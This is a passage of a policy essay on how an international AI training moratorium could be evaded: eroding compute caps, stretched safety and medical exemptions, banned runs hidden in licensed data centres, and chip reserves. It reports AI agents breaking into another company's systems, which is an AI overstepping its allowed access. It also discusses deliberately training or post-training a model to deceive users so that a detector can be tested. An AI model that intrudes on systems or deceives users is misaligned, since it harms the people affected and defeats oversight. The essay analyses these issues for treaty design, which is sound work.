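A cap on computation gets looser over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. A limit on the quantity of a nerve agent doesn't loosen in this way, because a tonne of it will be as deadly in three years as it is today.

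If the factor is g, a run allowed under a fixed cap can achieve after t years what would have taken

cap × gᵗ

at the start. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore worth 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the threefold rate. If progress were twice as fast, with a factor of six, it would be worth 10²⁴ × 6³ = 2.16 × 10²⁶.

| After three years | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
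| What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth, compared with the start | 27 times as much | 216 times as much |
| Cap needed to hold capability where it was | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Time 16 H100s would need to reach that lower cap | 27 days | 3.4 days |

At the start, the same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the draft leaves groups of that size unmonitored. After three years at the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match a model trained at the lower cap would also fall below 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold. A developer could then legally match models that were banned at the start without reporting the run. At the threefold rate, that would take a little over four years.

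These figures assume that the gains apply equally to runs of every size, and the sixfold rate is invented. The research restrictions are supposed to slow progress, and if they cut the yearly factor to 1.5, computation under the cap would be only 3.4 times as effective after three years. But progress is uneven, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

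At the threefold rate, the cap has to fall by 67 per cent a year to stay equally strict. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can lower it at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either refuses, the old cap returns and becomes less strict in effect each year. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the cap automatically every year unless the parties agreed to stop. Miotti's proposal requires a yearly review of the cap, which is weaker because a review can end without a decision.

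### Safety research that also raises capability

Stretching an exemption is the most likely form of abuse, because much safety research also makes models more useful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some dangers and also improves the product. A company could sincerely call such work safety research and profit from it.

The exemption in both MIRI-style texts covers safety "evaluations", which are tests of a model. This wording is usefully narrow because testing an existing model seldom requires a huge training run. The catch-all for other activities that the director-general deems safe is a problem because it is as open-ended as the "other peaceful purposes" of the Biological Weapons Convention.

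Medicine raises a similar problem. A general-purpose model can answer medical questions, so a developer could present one as medical technology. Inspectors could test this claim better than outsiders could test Japan's claims about whales, because the developer has to show them its code and data. If most of the training data had nothing to do with medicine, the stated purpose would be hard to believe.

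The research article in the paper restricts work that would "significantly" increase general capabilities, whatever the researcher's motive. Nuclear suppliers likewise disregarded motive when they banned all explosive uses of their exports, but an explosion is easier to recognise than a significant increase in capability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the word "significantly" and restricts any work that improves frontier methods. That rule is easier to apply, but it would restrict far more safety research.

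### A banned run in a permitted data centre

The drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Yudkowsky and Soares would let data centres keep running existing models (inference). The same chips can train new models, so a licensed data centre could hide a banned training run, as a vaccine plant in Iraq hid toxin production.

To detect this, inspectors could compare the work the chips could have done with the work their owner declared. They could also repeat some of the declared work and check that the results match. This would be a material balance for computation, with the same weakness as the accounts of a large nuclear plant. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 28 hours. If the owner diverted only 5 per cent of the chips' capacity, the run would take 23 days, and accounts with an error of a few per cent would not reliably reveal the diversion.

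Physical limits could help where accounting fails. With 2025 methods, training models needs much faster connections between chips than running them does, so inspectors could require slow cables in centres permitted only to run models. Scher and colleagues think monitoring built into the chips could take two to five years to make secure against a capable government. Until then, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

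The draft weakens these checks where a government would be most likely to cheat. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer visits by foreign inspectors. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Russia's closed military laboratories show how long such a gap can last. Each country's intelligence services would also monitor the other and would probably find a large secret data centre, but they might miss a hidden group of 1,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days.

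The draft would let members sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence, so a mistaken accusation could be very harmful. Analysts mistook Iraqi hydrogen generators for germ factories on evidence they thought was credible.

### Chips and skills kept ready

Even if every data centre obeyed the rules, a country could keep enough chips and trained staff to resume frontier training quickly. A centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

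Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. They estimate that if governments destroyed existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They choose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and because they think monitoring can work, but their draft allows limits on yearly chip production to stop members from building up a reserve.

Its withdrawal clause is much stronger than the one North Korea used. A member must give 12 months' notice instead of three, and must hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it leaves. But a government that has decided to break the agreement may also refuse to hand over its chips, and it could finish a banned training run long before the notice expired. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres.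 Neither would accept this easily, since the other could use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

Skills are harder to control than chips. The draft would have governments interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Monitoring a group that small is feasible, though it would seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. They also point to a programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

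### Governments and companies that approve their own runs

Japan issued its own whaling permits, and under Miotti's proposal each government would likewise regulate its own developers between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, the decision would rest with public AI safety institutes. They note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so a government could be judging companies it depends on for economic or military advantage.

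Because Scher and colleagues require two signatures, no country could approve its own run. But the United States and China, which are likely to want the most exemptions, would also control them, and each could approve the other's requests in return for approval of its own. Other members would have no vote, whereas methyl bromide exemptions needed the consent of all the parties.

AI companies fully controlled the pauses they announced in 2026. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It did not announce a halt to other kinds of training. In September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause that covered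 training, evaluation and some uses, but only "for our most capable models", the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning, but not in its other training.

The companies paused in response to security failures, not to hold capability at a fixed level. They chose what to stop and when to resume, so every exemption was self-judging.

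### Requests that grow

Neither MIRI's draft nor the book's limits the total amount of exempt training. Each request for an exemption could look reasonable even as the total rose every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by capping each country's total exempt production of the most dangerous agents at one tonne. An AI treaty could set a yearly limit on the total training done in exempt runs and lower it on a schedule.

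The presumption of approval for medical runs would similarly give developers a reason to call more of their runs medical, much as the United States counted some soil fumigation as quarantine treatment. A developer might also stay under the limit of 10²³ FLOP by dividing its work, because the limit applies to each post-training run and the draft by Scher and colleagues contains no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, but with an explicit rule they would not have to argue about it.

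The drafts also don't make exemptions expire each year or require applicants to look for ways to do without them, two conditions that helped shrink methyl bromide exemptions.

### A safety-research run and the Court's seven elements

Suppose a government institute has a technique for detecting when a model deceives its users. The institute wants to know whether the technique still works on a larger model, so it asks to train one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ban's threshold. It would deliberately train the model to deceive users, to see whether the technique detects the deception. The run would take about 58 days on 1,000 H100s.

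The seven elements that the International Court of Justice used for Japan's whaling can be turned into questions about this request.

| Element | What reviewers can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the restricted method | Whether the institute first tried its technique on existing models | Whether existing models are a fair substitute |
| Scale | Number of chips, hours and planned FLOP | How large a model has to be to answer the question |
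| Choice of size | Whether a written calculation supports 5 × 10²⁴ | Whether the effect it is designed to detect matters |
| Plan against performance | Computer logs and saved copies of the model | Whether an early result was clear enough to stop |
| Time frame | End date and points at which to stop and review | Whether a follow-up run is justified |
| Scientific output | Whether the results answer the stated question | How valuable they are |
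| Cooperation | Whether outside researchers took part and had access | Whether they had any real influence |

The institute would have the most trouble with the first row. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the institute is requesting. The institute could plant its deceptive habit in that model by post-training, within the limit of 10²³ FLOP. It might reply that a habit learned late is shallower than one learned from the start, and so easier to find. This is plausible, but the institute could run the smaller experiment first. Reviewers should refuse the request unless it has, much as the expert panel wanted Japan to finish its simulations before it killed more whales.

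Reviewers would have better records than the judges had. Chips can log the computations they run, and a saved copy of a model lets someone else repeat a test. But the Court ruled on JARPA II after more than eight years of hunting, while reviewers would have to decide on a training run before it began. They would not know what scientific results the run would produce or whether the institute would keep to its plan. They could reduce this problem by approving the run in stages and testing the model at each stage.

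Publication is also a weaker sign of good faith for AI research than it was for whaling. Publishing results that explain how to build a more capable model could do harm, and the draft forbids members from publishing prohibited research. An honest institute might therefore have little it could publish, so reviewers would have to read its results in confidence.

None of the seven elements measures danger, which was not at issue in the whaling case. A training run could have a sound design, a justified size and excellent partners, and still produce a model nobody can control. An AI treaty would therefore need a separate safety test and a limit with no research exemption, such as the one Bilge proposes for his joint laboratory.

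It would also need a rule for what happens to the model after the research ends. Japan's whaling institute earned income by selling meat from its research catch, and a laboratory could do the same with a model trained under a carve-out. The training articles in the two MIRI-style texts do not restrict commercial use of such a model. If the laboratory had to delete the model or keep it sealed for research, a company would gain much less from disguising a product as an experiment.

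### Whether the analogies hold

**Software is easy to copy.** Inspectors can count whales, centrifuges and tonnes of gas, but anyone can copy a trained model in minutes. The drafts therefore control the chips needed for training instead of trying to count copies. UN inspectors in Iraq similarly counted growth medium instead of bacteria. Controlling chips works for models that nobody has trained yet, but it does not help once an exempt model leaks, because no government could recall the copies. Scholefield and colleagues also report a concern that thieves could remove a stolen model's safety filters. Strong security should therefore be a condition of any exemption.

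**Companies matter more than governments.** Treaties bind states, but private companies train most of the leading models, so a moratorium would have to reach private firms, as earlier treaties did. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it controlled methyl bromide through the EPA. Governments have unusual leverage over AI companies because so few firms make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues.

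The comparison with methyl bromide is still too optimistic, because growers could accept a substitute. An AI company that wants a more capable model wants the thing the treaty bans, so its position is closer to that of Japan's whalers.

**One violation may be irreversible.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force after North Korea built a bomb, but Scher and colleagues argue that the world might not survive a single superintelligence. If they are right, none of the earlier treaties is a sufficient model, because all of them were violated. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, writing that precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective. The closest parallel is peaceful nuclear explosions, for which the only useful limit on states without nuclear weapons was zero. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty should allow no exempt runs near the level that its members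 consider dangerous.

People disagree about where that level is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller will find a near-total ban excessive, and the history of other treaties cannot settle that disagreement.

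**Strict limits may block useful safety work.** Some AI companies hope to automate safety research using more capable models, which a halt would deny them. Scher and colleagues reply that early versions of these models may be unable to make AI safe, or may not be trustworthy enough to be given the task, and call the plan an irresponsible gamble. Researchers could still spend years studying the existing models above the cap, but nobody knows how much of what they learn would apply to later systems built by different methods.

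To avoid a result like India's morphine shortage, an AI treaty could give reviewers a deadline, make them explain each refusal and allow appeals. If the deadline passed without an answer, the request should go to the appeal body, and the training run should not start in the meantime.
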